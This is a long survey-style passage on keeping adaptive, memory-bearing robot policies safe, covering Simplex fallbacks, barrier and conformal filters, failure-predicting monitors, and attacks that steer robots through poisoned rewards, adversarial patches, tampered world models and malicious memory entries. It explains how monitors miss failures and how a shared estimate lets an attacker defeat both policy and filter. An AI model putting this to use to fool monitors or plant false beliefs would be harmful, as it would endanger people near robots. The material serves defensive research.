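All of these experiments took place in simulation, where the simulator gave the agent a signal measuring how much harm each step did. Moeini and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs such a signal and that choosing a suitable budget may take expert knowledge. They also recommend using the method alongside human oversight and other safety mechanisms. A real robot can measure forces and motor currents, but it may have no sensor that detects a scratched table or a near miss.

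A robot that fails to detect some harmful contacts underestimates how much of its safety budget it has used. If it detects only half of them, and all contacts count equally, a recorded average cost of 1 means a true average of 2. Its memory also marks some harmful places as harmless, so a policy that prefers paths with no observed cost, like that of Kwon and colleagues' teacher, would go back to them.

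The simulated agents also survive their mistakes. In SafeDarkRoom, an agent that steps on an obstacle receives a penalty of 1 and continues with better information. A real robot that falls down a stairwell on its first attempt has no later episodes in which to use what it learned, so it needs to know about such hazards before it starts.

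## Can a runtime monitor or filter catch a bad adaptation?

Even a well-trained policy with frozen weights may choose a dangerous action after an unusual history. Engineers can add software that checks the robot while it works. A runtime filter replaces or reweights unsafe proposed actions, whereas a runtime monitor only raises an alarm. Many of these checks treat the policy as a black box, so they can be used even when nobody can interpret its memory. But they have to predict how the robot will move, and that may depend on the same hidden friction or payload that the policy must infer.

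### A simple controller in reserve

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts: an unverified high-performance controller, a simple controller designed for safety, and a module that decides which of the two is in control. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a module that switches to the simple controller when the complex one's actions may lead to unsafe behaviour, and switches back once the system is safe and stable.

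The simple controller, unlike the complex one, doesn't have to be able to do the task, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference as fundamental to Simplex. For a robot that carries dishes, the fallback could just stop the robot and keep it standing still. Engineers prove that the fallback can recover from every state in some region, and the module has to switch to it before the robot leaves that region. The proof doesn't depend on the complex controller's memory, so it holds however large or hard to interpret that memory is.

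If engineers can certify only a small region as safe, the module will often interrupt the complex controller. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues reduce this problem for mobile robots by constructing the region during operation to suit the current context, and by switching between several fallbacks (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026). They report that the robot stayed safe when they injected faults, and that the system shielded a controller trained by imitation.

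Simplex needs a model good enough to recognise the edge of the safe region, a fallback that works from there, and enough time to switch. Even a fallback as simple as "hold still" can fail, as in the toy arm example. If the fallback uses the stale load estimate to support the hand, the hand rises just as it does under the adaptive controller. A mechanical brake on the joints would not need a load estimate.

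### The barrier condition

Simplex replaces the complex controller completely, but a filter can make smaller corrections. The designer chooses a safety margin h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. (This h is the usual symbol for the margin and has nothing to do with the hidden state.) The filter then allows only actions whose next state x′ satisfies

h(x′) ≥ (1 − α)h(x)

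where α is a number between 0 and 1. If h(x) is zero or more, the right-hand side is too, so the next state is also safe. Repeating the argument at every step shows that the safe set is forward invariant. If the robot somehow starts outside the set, the violation shrinks by at least a fraction α at each step.

*CSF* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applies this condition to the planned movements of a humanoid robot. The margin measures how closely a plan resembles a forbidden movement, such as punching a person, and the filter shifts the plan towards a safe alternative. The filter cut dangerous events by up to 90% and preserved 88% to 100% of harmless movements. The invariance proof covers only the plan, so the safety of the robot's actual motion depends on how well the robot follows it.

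For a physical example, take a wheeled robot at a distance D from an obstacle. Let the margin be the distance that would remain after full braking:

h = D − v²/(2μg)

Here v is the speed, μ the friction coefficient and g = 9.81 m/s². At 2 m/s with μ = 0.8, the robot needs 0.25 m to stop. If it runs fifty steps a second at constant speed, h falls by 4 cm a step. With α = 0.1, the filter allows this until h reaches 40 cm and then slows the robot gradually. With α = 1, it doesn't intervene until the last moment. Full braking keeps h constant, so the filter always permits at least one action if the value of μ is right.

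### A slippery floor

On a wet floor with μ = 0.3, the same robot needs 0.68 m to stop. If its filter uses μ = 0.8 and α = 1, it starts braking 0.25 m from the obstacle and hits it at 1.6 m/s, nearly 80% of its original speed. With a more cautious α of 0.1, it starts slowing earlier but still hits the obstacle at about 0.9 m/s. Each tenth of a second of delay before braking adds another 20 cm to the stopping distance.

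If the filter takes its value of μ from the policy's estimate, or infers friction from the same history, the two are likely to make the same mistake. For example, the policy proposes a high speed because its history suggests good grip, and the filter approves it for the same reason. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of redundancy, because copies of a component can all fail together. The remedy is to use different algorithms or different sensors, such as a camera that detects water on the floor. A shared estimate would also let anyone who can manipulate the estimator's inputs defeat both the policy and the filter.

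The robot's history may not even contain enough information to estimate the friction coefficient μ. A wheel that hasn't slipped shows only that the floor provided at least as much grip as the wheel used. If the robot has never accelerated or braked harder than 1 m/s², its record shows only that μ is at least 0.1, and at 0.1 the stopping distance would be 2 m. A network that estimates 0.8 from such a record is relying on the floors it was trained on. The robot could learn more by braking hard now and then, but there is a long-standing conflict between probing and caution.

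A filter can avoid estimating friction by always assuming the worst case. If the worst-case friction coefficient is 0.3 and the robot must be able to stop within 0.25 m, its top speed is 1.2 m/s, even on a dry floor. If the worst-case coefficient is 0.1, the limit is 0.7 m/s.

A filter can use an estimate together with a bound on its error. If friction is estimated at 0.6, give or take 0.2, the filter plans for 0.4 and allows 0.51 m to stop from 2 m/s. If further evidence narrows the uncertainty to 0.05, the filter plans for 0.55 and the distance falls to 0.37 m. The robot can therefore move faster as it learns, and it is safe as long as the true friction stays within the bound. It is difficult to find a bound reliable enough for this.

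### Adaptive shielding

Many recent filters get their bound from conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a margin. Suppose a robot has recorded how far it overran the predicted stopping point in each of 100 stops. To keep the chance of exceeding the margin on the next stop at 2% or less, it sets the margin to the 99th-smallest overrun (⌈101 × 0.98⌉ = 99), which is the second largest. This works for any distribution of errors, but the next stop must be exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that every ordering of the 101 errors is equally likely. If all 100 stops were on dry floors and the next is on a wet one, the chance of exceeding the margin could be well above 2%.

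Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, built such a filter for simulated wheeled robots. Gravity, mass, friction, damping and inertia differed from one episode to the next. The filter predicts the next state as a weighted sum,

ŝ′ = b₁g₁(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a)

where each g is a neural network with frozen weights. The coefficients b are the filter's memory, and the software recalculates them by least squares from observed movements. When the robot comes near a hazard, the filter draws several candidate actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead. For hazards defined by distance, it then calculates

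score = (predicted distance − required distance) − 2Γ

where Γ is the conformal bound on the prediction error. The factor of 2 allows for errors in the positions of both the robot and the hazard. The filter picks at random among the best candidates with positive scores. If there are none, it takes the candidate with the highest score, although that action may be unsafe.

Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

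δ + ε̄(1 − δ)

if the prediction error exceeds Γ at no more than a fraction δ of steps. The other term, ε̄, is the long-run share of steps at which no action passes the check. If δ is 2%, as in their experiments, and ε̄ is 5%, the limit is 6.9%. Even if ε̄ is zero, a limit of 2% would allow one violation a second at fifty steps a second. An unfiltered comparison policy had violations in 0.6% to 2.5% of steps on the eight robot-task combinations, and was already below 2% on five of them. The theorem therefore says little about whether the filter makes the robot safer.

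The measured benefit is also uncertain. Kwon and colleagues tested the filter with four different numbers of candidate actions on each of the eight combinations, always together with a training method that discourages unsafe actions. At the end of training, the violation rate was lower than the unfiltered policy's in 19 of 32 comparisons, not far from what chance would produce. The unfiltered policy, though, was given the true hidden parameters and did not have to estimate them. The researchers report that in tests with more extreme parameters and extra obstacles, their method balanced return and violations better than the comparison methods.

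The policy receives the same coefficients b as the filter, so a bad estimate affects both, and only the error margin Γ offers protection. Γ isn't available for the first 100 steps of each episode, while the software collects the errors needed to calculate it, so the robot has no error margin when it has the least data about its own dynamics. The simulations also kept the hidden parameters fixed within each episode. If the floor became wet halfway through, many of the errors used to calculate Γ would come from when it was dry.

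### Filtering by the remaining budget

The latent Q-barrier filter, which Kwon and colleagues presented in 2026, protects a cost budget instead of a distance. They added it to SCARED, the budget-aware policy with frozen weights. For each candidate action a, the filter calculates a margin

b = B − Q(a)

where B is what remains of the episode's budget and Q(a) is the predicted cost from now until the end of the episode. Four trained networks predict this cost, and the filter uses the highest prediction. When there are only a few possible actions, it changes the policy's probabilities to

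new weight = π(a) · exp(−max(0, −b))

and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the remaining budget is 1 and the policy would go left with probability 80% and right with probability 20%. If the predicted cost is 3 for left and 0 for right, the filter multiplies the weight for left by e⁻² ≈ 0.14, and the chance of going left drops to 35%. The filter discourages overspending but never forbids it. A version that does forbid it performed about as well in most environments.

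The guarantee covers one step at a time. With b as the margin of the chosen action, the best margin available at the next step is at least

b − E − Lε

E is the amount by which the predicted cost falls short of the next cost plus the predicted cost after that. ε is the error in predicting the next internal state, and L limits how steeply the predicted cost changes with that state. These errors add up over an episode, and each step at which the filter doesn't choose the lowest-cost candidate adds a further term. Over 30 steps, an error of 0.1 a step would alone allow the total cost to exceed its budget by 3.

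Kwon and colleagues checked a closely related version of the first error on test tasks. The cost prediction was high enough on about 90% of steps in three environments, but only 72% in SafeDarkRoom and 70.5% in HalfCheetah. They write that their analysis "does not certify closed-loop safety".

The experimental results are better than the guarantee. The table shows the change from unfiltered SCARED, averaged over a range of budgets.

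| Benchmark | Change in total return | Change in mean cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | +54% | −44% |
| Point | +36% | −2% |
| Car | +10% | −1% |
| Ant | +31% | −74% |
| HalfCheetah | −39% | −81% |

In Point and Car, the filter initially raised the cost. Its cost was lower than SCARED's from the third episode in Point and the second in Car, and over the rest of the adaptation it reduced costs by 25% and 20%. The early episodes probably explain why the overall reduction is so small. The filter and the policy use the same encoder for the history, so at the start neither has any information about where this task's hazards are. In HalfCheetah the filter was overcautious, which Kwon and colleagues link to its unusually large prediction errors there.

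### Monitors that predict failure

A monitor doesn't have to find a better action, so it can work without a model of the plant. One approach is to measure how unfamiliar the policy's internal state is. *SAFE* (2025) tests several such measures on vision-language-action models and compares them with a detector trained on both successful and failed runs. Each detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random failed run above a random successful one, so guessing gives 50%. In simulation, the best unfamiliarity measure averaged 81% on tasks used to train the detectors and 74% on new tasks. The two versions of the trained detector scored 81% and 82% on the training tasks, and 78% and 77% on the new ones.

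Unfamiliar memory states are a poor sign of failure in a robot that is supposed to handle new situations, because a new payload may produce states that never occurred in training even if the robot is adapting well. A bad memory can also look normal. When the toy arm drops its load, its estimate of 5 kg is the same as it was a moment earlier, when it was correct. A monitor that checked only the hidden state would miss the problem, because the danger comes from combining that estimate with an empty hand.

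A monitor also needs a threshold for its alarm. *SAFE* uses a conformal threshold that varies over the course of a run. With a setting of 10%, at most 10% of successful runs should trigger an alarm, but this doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets targets for both false alarms and missed failures. Its detector, VLA-TuG, learns only from the part of each failed run before the failure, so that it looks for signs of an upcoming failure. If the calibration data can't support the requested targets, the method returns no threshold.

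The method declined to certify a threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated test configurations, depending on the target. These refusals are useful because an engineer learns before deployment that the monitor isn't good enough. On familiar tasks, the method met both its false-alarm and early-detection targets in every configuration it certified. On new tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of certified configurations and the early-detection target in 57% to 90%. Two standard conformal methods met their false-alarm targets on new tasks in at most 21% of configurations.

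The next table gives the share of failures caught in time, averaged over permitted false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A monitor that flagged runs at random from the start would score 20%.

| Setting | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, new tasks held out | 67.9% | 40.2% | 64.6% | 40.4% |
| Simulation, whole skills held out | 67.8% | 39.0% | 62.5% | 30.1% |
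| Real robot | 47.6% | 25.8% | 44.5% | 25.1% |

On a real robot doing a new task, both detectors were only a little better than random alarms. Podolinsky and colleagues also generously count an alarm as "in time" if it comes at or before the moment of failure. Their score therefore doesn't distinguish five seconds of warning from none, but the wheeled robot on the wet floor needs 0.68 seconds to stop. In their simulations, the policy planned 0.4 seconds of movement at a time and the detector read the policy's state once per plan, so it could miss a sudden change for up to 0.4 seconds. The detector's calculation adds only about a tenth of a millisecond.

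*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) aims to warn earlier by predicting the consequences of proposed actions as well as judging the current state. It reports a good balance between accuracy and early warning.

Changes in the scene also weaken detectors. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE on a real arm with new objects, clutter and different lighting. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. With one of the two policies, SAFE scored 0.41. Adding altered scenes and reworded instructions to its training and calibration raised this to 0.54, but flagging every run as a failure would have scored 0.73. With the other policy, SAFE scored 0.75 without these additions and 0.81 with them, and flagging every run would have scored 0.77.

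These tests contained many failures, which makes alarms look more reliable than they would be on a robot that rarely fails. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of failures and raises false alarms in 10% of successful runs. If half of all runs fail, 89% of its alarms are correct. If one run in a hundred fails, only 7% of its alarms are correct, and the robot's operators may soon stop responding to them.

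Another kind of monitor checks whether a policy's plans stay consistent. *Sentinel*, described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), compares successive planned movements. It also uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing, because a stalled robot can still have consistent plans. An adapting robot may also change its plan because it has learned something, so inconsistency doesn't always indicate failure. *FailureSpot* (2026) addresses part of this problem by marking when a robot leaves normal execution and, if it recovers, when it returns. Stopping the robot at every deviation would prevent it from correcting its own mistakes.

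A more basic limitation of the detector studies is that none of the recorded failures came from a bad adaptation. The policies in *SAFE*, *SAFECAST* and the VLA-TuG experiments choose their actions from the current images and instruction, in some cases with the robot's pose, and carry no memory of the run that would let them adapt. The results show that a policy's internal state can contain signs of failure, but nobody has measured whether those signs appear when the policy has confidently inferred the wrong friction.

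### Does calibration survive a change in behaviour?

In-context adaptation doesn't by itself break a conformal guarantee, because engineers can calibrate on whole deployments, which already include the changes in behaviour. But like the bound from counting clean deployments, the guarantee stops applying when the robot's history includes something those runs lacked, such as a drive across a wet floor.

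Installing the filter can break the guarantee too. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe a circular dependence. Engineers calculate the safety margin from the model's errors, but the margin changes how the robot moves and therefore what errors occur. In their counterexample the model is

dx/dt = u

while the real system follows

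dx/dt = −(1 + x)u

and is safe when x is at least 0. During calibration the command u is always negative, so the real system moves away from the edge and every run is safe. From these runs the engineers calculate an error bound r, and the new filter requires

u + γx ≥ r

where γ is a positive constant. According to the model, this keeps the system safe for any error up to r. At the edge, where x = 0, the filter therefore commands at least r, and the real system moves out of the safe set. The model's error there is at least 2r, twice the calibrated bound, because the calibration runs never included such a command.

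Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues solve this by changing the filter in small steps, collecting new calibration runs after each one, and limiting how much the error can grow between steps. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses the same problem for several interacting agents, where updating the margins can change the behaviour on which the guarantee depends. Recalibrating after each small change suits filters that engineers revise between deployments. It doesn't help a robot that has just driven onto a wet floor and can't stop to collect a hundred calibration runs.

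Other methods adjust for a shift without new runs, but they require some information about it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such methods depend on how the calibration and deployment distributions are related, which is hard to evaluate when there are many variables. Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, generate synthetic calibration data to match an observed quantity such as traffic density. Friction and payload are a problem here because the robot can't observe them directly. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) assumes that a new policy changes which states are visited but not the distribution of errors in any given state. A wet floor violates this assumption because the same position and speed lead to a different stopping distance.

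A robot that can't correct for a shift may still be able to detect it. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) suggests comparing each new observation with the earlier ones and tracking the resulting p-values. A simple version starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/(2√p) after each stop, where p is the share of stops so far that overran at least as far as the latest one, counting the latest itself. If nothing has changed, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching the alarm threshold of 20. The score will usually fall well below 1 over 100 ordinary stops on dry floors, so the engineer would reset it to 1 regularly. Just after a reset, two stops in a row that each overran further than any before would raise it to about 25 and trigger the alarm. The alarm would come only after the second overrun, and the first may already have caused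 a collision.

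## Can an adversary steer a robot through its history?

The floors in these examples were wet by chance. An adversary could shape a robot's history on purpose, by pushing on its arm, putting something in front of its camera or falsifying a signal it learns from. The robot might then make its mistake after the interference has stopped, when every sensor reading is genuine.

Interference can cause harm after it ends through either part of the extended state (x, h). It can leave the robot in a bad physical state x, such as off balance or with its gripper caught behind a drawer handle. This can happen to any robot, whether or not its controller has a memory. Interference can also leave a false estimate in the policy's memory h, so that a robot in a good physical state acts on the wrong friction or load. This second problem is specific to controllers that adapt in context.

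The remedies also differ, because moving the arm back to a safe pose doesn't correct a false estimate, and clearing the memory doesn't free a caught gripper.

### One false number

A very small example can separate the two routes. It has one measured quantity x, one unknown constant a, a command u and a disturbance d:

x′ = ax + u + d

The controller tries to hold x at 0.01. At each step it estimates a by least squares, which means choosing the value â that minimises the sum of (x′ − u − âx)² over the last N steps. It then commands

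u = 0.01 − âx

If â is correct and nothing disturbs the plant, the next x is 0.01 wherever x started. A single step therefore undoes any displacement, so the physical route can't do lasting harm here.

Suppose an adversary applies d = 1.5x. The plant then obeys x′ = (a + 1.5)x + u, exactly like a plant with a larger a. Once the disturbance has lasted N steps, â equals a + 1.5, x sits at 0.01 and the tracking looks perfect. The adversary can also make the start inconspicuous by introducing the disturbance gradually. With N = 20, a sudden disturbance raises x to 0.059 before the estimate catches up, but one that builds up evenly over 1,000 steps never moves x more than 2% from its target.

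When the disturbance stops, the loop becomes

x′ = 0.01 − (â − a)x

The error in the estimate starts at 1.5, and any error above 1 makes x swing back and forth with growing amplitude. As new data arrive, the error becomes

â − a = 1.5 · D/(D + C)

where D is the sum of x² over the disturbed steps still in memory, and C is the same sum over the clean steps since. The true a has dropped out, so the result is the same for every plant of this form.

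With N = 20, x goes to −0.005, 0.017, −0.014 and 0.027, nearly three times its target. After that the swings shrink, and on the 21st step x is back at exactly 0.01. At fifty steps a second, this takes 0.4 seconds.

With N = 200, x swings between −0.071 and 0.087. The swings mostly stop after about 15 steps, but x then settles about a third below its target and slowly returns to it. It is off target for 200 steps, or four seconds.

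The longer memory prolongs the effect because a disturbed step keeps influencing the estimate until it is N steps old. It also makes the swings bigger. To bring the error below 1, C has to exceed half of D, and with N = 200 there is ten times as much disturbed data to outweigh. The clean data can outweigh it quickly only if x moves a lot, so the swings have to be about √10 ≈ 3.2 times as large. (This resembles bursting in classical adaptive control, where the burst itself supplies the data that correct the estimate.)

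The controller's estimate was correct while the disturbance lasted. The plant behaved as if its constant were a + 1.5, and a controller with a fixed, correct a would have let x grow without limit. The estimate became wrong only when the disturbance stopped. Nothing in the earlier data could have predicted this, so the controller can only try to detect the change quickly or limit how much it relies on what it has learned.

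### Poisoned rewards

The clearest experiments on the memory route involve no robot. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) studies a transformer called DPT, which its developers trained to predict the best action from a record of past actions and rewards. Its weights stay fixed during the test. The researchers gave it 500 pulls on five slot machines with unknown average payouts between 0 and 1. An attacker could falsify the reward reported to the transformer on 40% of the pulls, but the machines never changed.

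In this study, a false reward can affect later choices only through the transformer's memory, because a slot machine has no pose or balance to disturb.

The attacks were strong. An attacker that spent its whole budget on one machine could lower that machine's apparent average by 1.2, more than the full range of true averages. (The budget was a penalty in the attacker's training, so an attacker could exceed it at a price.)

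As a defence, the researchers trained the transformer further while a population of attackers learned to mislead it. The resulting model, AT-DPT, learned to predict the best action from records that contained false rewards. The table shows how much reward each learner lost over 500 pulls, compared with always choosing the best machine. Choosing at random would lose about 167. A fixed attacker falsifies each machine's rewards by a constant amount, and an adaptive attacker reacts to the learner's past choices.

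| Learner | No attack | Fixed attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT, undefended | 12.1 | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| AT-DPT, trained against fixed attackers | 13.8 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| AT-DPT, trained against adaptive attackers | 21.3 | 38.0 | 37.1 |
| Standard algorithm designed to resist false rewards | 15.8 | 88.4 | 85.1 |

Training against fixed attackers removed most of the damage those attackers could do and barely worsened performance when there was no attack. But it gave little or no protection against an adaptive attacker. The result was 88.1 with this training and 97.9 with no defense, a difference too small to distinguish when both figures are uncertain by about 20. Training against adaptive attackers worked against both kinds. It also seems to have made the learner worse at learning when there was no attack, though the figure for that, 21.3, is uncertain by 9.

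Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that the defended transformer has learned which tasks are likely, so implausible rewards affect it less. This is probably right, but the same defence will also make a robot slow to adapt to a real but unusual change.

The defense's reduction of reward in normal use was clearer in a small grid world with two goals, one worth twice as much as the other. The undefended transformer's reward fell from 307 to 144 under an attacker trained against it. The defended version earned 242 under an attacker trained against it, and 267 with no attack, about 13% less than the undefended version. In a simulated 3D world where the agent navigates by small camera images, the defended version's rewards with and without an attack were too close to tell apart.

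The attacks in these tests never stopped, so the results show that false history can steer a policy but not how long the effect lasts once an attack ends. Many robots receive no reward signal while they work. The walking robot in *RMA*, for example, receives only its own states and actions. Policies that learn from a reported cost are more vulnerable, because an attacker who suppresses the cost signal can make a hazard look safe.

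### After the patch is gone

An adversarial patch is a pattern optimised to mislead a network when it appears in a camera image. Most studies leave the patch in view throughout the task. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed the patch partway through and measured whether the robot could still finish.

They tested OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, on simulated manipulation tasks. With the patch always present, success on a set of long tasks fell from 91% to 9%. For the main experiment, they saved the simulation at several moments after the patch had begun to change the robot's actions, then restarted it from each one with a clean image and the same number of steps left.

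Earlier errors of any kind might make a robot do badly after such a restart, so the researchers added several comparisons. One replaced the optimised patch with a random pattern in the same place. Another removed the patch and added random errors to the robot's actions, matched in size to those the patch caused. A third kept those errors in one direction throughout an episode, because errors that all point the same way carry the arm further. The table shows how often the robot finished the long tasks after the interference ended.

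| Interference continued for | Adversarial patch | Matched errors, one direction | Matched errors, changing direction | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| 0.4 s | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| 0.8 s | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 2 s | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% |

After two seconds, the gap between the adversarial patch and the one-directional errors was 51 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 38 to 62). On a second set of tasks, the gap was 46 points. So neither the size of the errors nor their steady direction explains the damage, and Wu and colleagues couldn't identify what does. No object left the workspace, and every failed run ran out of steps. On the long tasks, the robot spent more time touching things after the adversarial patch than after the random one, but on the other set it hardly touched anything after either patch.

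This is good evidence for the physical route but no evidence for the memory route. The policy chooses its actions from the current images and the robot's current pose, so once the image was clean, only the positions of the robot and the objects could carry the effect forward.

In one small exception, a standard snapshot of the simulator left out the gripper controller's internal command, and this omission alone could noticeably change the robot's first action after a restart. The researchers had to save that command along with the physical state to make a restarted run match the original. A robot whose policy has no memory may therefore still have some in other components, such as the gripper controller.

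The same method could separate the two routes for a policy that does have memory. A researcher would save the physical state and the hidden state at the end of the interference, then swap each in turn for its counterpart from an undisturbed run. In the least-squares example, the controller recovers from a disturbed x in one step if its memory is clean, but a disturbed memory produces the whole swing even when x is clean. For a trained network, the researcher would also need to swap memories between two undisturbed runs as a control, because a memory that doesn't match the robot's pose could cause trouble by itself.

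### Simulated agents with memory

Zhang, Tan and colleagues came closer to testing this in *ARB4WM* (2026). They used four agents of the Dreamer family, which choose actions using a recurrent summary of what they have seen. On four simulated control tasks, the researchers altered the camera images during only the first or only the second half of each episode.

Interference in the first half of the task did more damage than interference in the second half. The most robust agent's average score was 0.75 after first-half interference and 0.81 after second-half interference, where an undisturbed agent scores close to 1. Another agent scored 0.68 and 0.79. These averages cover six kinds of interference, including plain random noise. The difference suggests that interference had a lasting effect, that some parts of the task are more sensitive than others, or both.

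Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to false information that persists in the recurrent memory. That may be part of the cause, but an agent that has acted on altered images for half an episode is also in a worse physical position. The early part of a task can also be harder, for example when the agent has to swing a pole up before balancing it. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

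In the same study, the agents' memory seemed to recover when enough of the images they saw were clean. The most robust agent scored 0.77 when the researchers altered every second image and 0.94 when they altered only every fourth.

*TrojanWorld* (2026) offers more direct evidence about memory. In its experiments, a visual trigger changed what a recurrent agent preferred to do. The new preference outlasted the trigger, then faded gradually as clean images arrived. However, the attacker had altered the agent's learned world model before deployment. The result shows that recurrent memory can retain a harmful preference, but not that an outsider could create one in a robot that had not been tampered with. The memory analysis also covers only two simulated cases.

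### Toppling a walking robot

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), Shi, Zhang and colleagues showed that learned disturbances could destabilise a real four-legged robot. They trained one network to disturb another within limits they considered realistic, and rewarded the first for tilting, shaking or overloading the robot.

Their first target was a simple walking policy that takes only the current sensor values and its previous command as input. In simulation, four standard push tests never made the robot fall in 1,000 trials, while the trained adversary, pushing no harder, made it fall every time. The researchers also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the robot by joystick, and only three succeeded.

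The second target was a much more capable policy, which had controlled a walking robot in a mission of DARPA's underground robotics competition. It has a recurrent memory and receives several past joint positions as input. On the real robot, the adversary altered the movement commands and the robot's estimate of its tilt. The robot lost its balance when the tilt errors could reach 3 degrees, but not when they were limited to 2 degrees. The robot's estimator made errors of almost 3 degrees during ordinary indoor walking, so the disturbance was unusual mainly in its timing.

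This was a physical robot with a memory, but the interference continued until the robot lost its balance, so the experiment doesn't show an effect that outlasts the interference. The false readings at each moment may have been enough to unbalance the robot, with its memory contributing little.

Shi and colleagues then retrained the policy, with the adversary present in 5% of the simulated runs. New adversaries couldn't make the retrained robot fall even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees, and its walking accuracy hardly changed. The defense reduced normal performance much less than it did in the defended transformers, perhaps because the robot only had to keep its balance and didn't have to distinguish reliable evidence from unreliable evidence. The researchers caution that their search isn't guaranteed to find every weakness. In another test, a robot retrained to withstand pushes to the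 left still fell when they pushed it to the right, until a second round of training corrected that.

### Has anyone done this to a physical robot?

Nobody appears to have interfered with a physical robot running an untampered policy, stopped, and then shown that a false belief left in its memory caused later harm. The October survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that few of the studies it examined test whether long-lived memory errors lead to harm in operation.

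Several other studies have attacked real robot arms, but not through the robot's history. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, placed a patch in view of a policy that acts on the current image and instruction. In *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an arm carried out the attackers' chosen sequence of movements in half of the trials, but the attackers had tampered with the policy's training data, and the policy had no memory. *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026) describes a robot policy that returns to its trained behaviour once the interference stops, as expected of a policy that acts on current observations.

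The closest physical evidence for attacks through a robot's history comes from driving. The survey describes an experiment in which Lou and colleagues placed objects near a parked car, which changed the motion history that another vehicle's software inferred from its laser scanner data. The false history altered the predicted motion and the vehicle's plan. The researchers used real sensor data but didn't have a vehicle carry out the plan, so the experiment shows that physical objects can create a false motion history, but not what happens when a vehicle acts on it.

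On the last flight of X-15-3, a spin left the adaptive gains too high for the dive that followed. Although this was an accident, and the controller's memory was only a few gains with a hand-written update rule, it shows that a disturbance can leave a physical machine with a harmful hidden state after the disturbance has ended. The lack of a demonstrated attack through history on learned policies is therefore weak evidence that they are safe, particularly since most attack studies have used policies without memory.

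How long a false belief could last depends on the design. *RMA* keeps half a second of history, and the two-legged version in *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) keeps about two seconds. With either, an adversary would have to act just before the moment of harm, when interfering directly might be as easy. RoboTTT's fast weights can carry information for minutes, and a written archive like LEXP's can carry it for as long as the robot is in service. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that a single malicious entry can influence software agents for a long time, and that agents which write and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit. Robots with the same kind of memory probably share the weakness, though the study didn't test any.

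### What each defence costs

Adversarial training somewhat reduces ordinary performance and protects mainly against the kinds of attack used in training. Most of the other defences restrict the memory directly, and the least-squares example shows the drawback of each.

The simplest restriction is a shorter memory. With N = 20, the false belief disappears ten times sooner than with N = 200, and the swings are about a third as large. But if each step also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, the estimate of a has a standard error of 0.022 instead of 0.007. With a short memory, the robot also forgets whatever it learned earlier in a task.

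An engineer can instead limit how far the estimate may move. Suppose they know the usual value of a and keep â within 0.9 of it. The disturbance d = 1.5x then holds x at 0.025, so the tracking no longer looks perfect. When the disturbance stops, the error in the estimate is at most 0.9, so the swings shrink from the start. x goes to −0.0125, then 0.021, and never returns to 0.025. But the controller can no longer adapt fully to a real change. If a new payload raises a by 1.5, x stays at 0.025 instead of returning to 0.01. If it raises a by more than 1.9, x grows without limit, although the unrestricted controller would have adapted. As with the toy arm, the safe limits may also depend on the physical state.

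Limiting how fast the estimate may move can be much worse than limiting how far it may move. If â can change by only 0.01 per step, the adversary needs at least 150 steps to shift it by 1.5. After the disturbance stops, the error takes 50 steps to fall from 1.5 to 1, and during those steps the swings in x grow more than ten-thousandfold. The limit slows the correction as much as the deception because the controller cannot distinguish between them. A speed limit is therefore safe only if the loop stays stable with every estimate the controller might hold in the meantime, which requires a limit on distance as well.

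A reset erases the false belief, but also everything useful in the robot's memory. Resetting the memory every ten minutes prevents interference from affecting the robot's beliefs for longer than that, but the robot has to relearn its load and task each time. As with the toy arm, a reset can itself be dangerous if the robot is holding something heavy.

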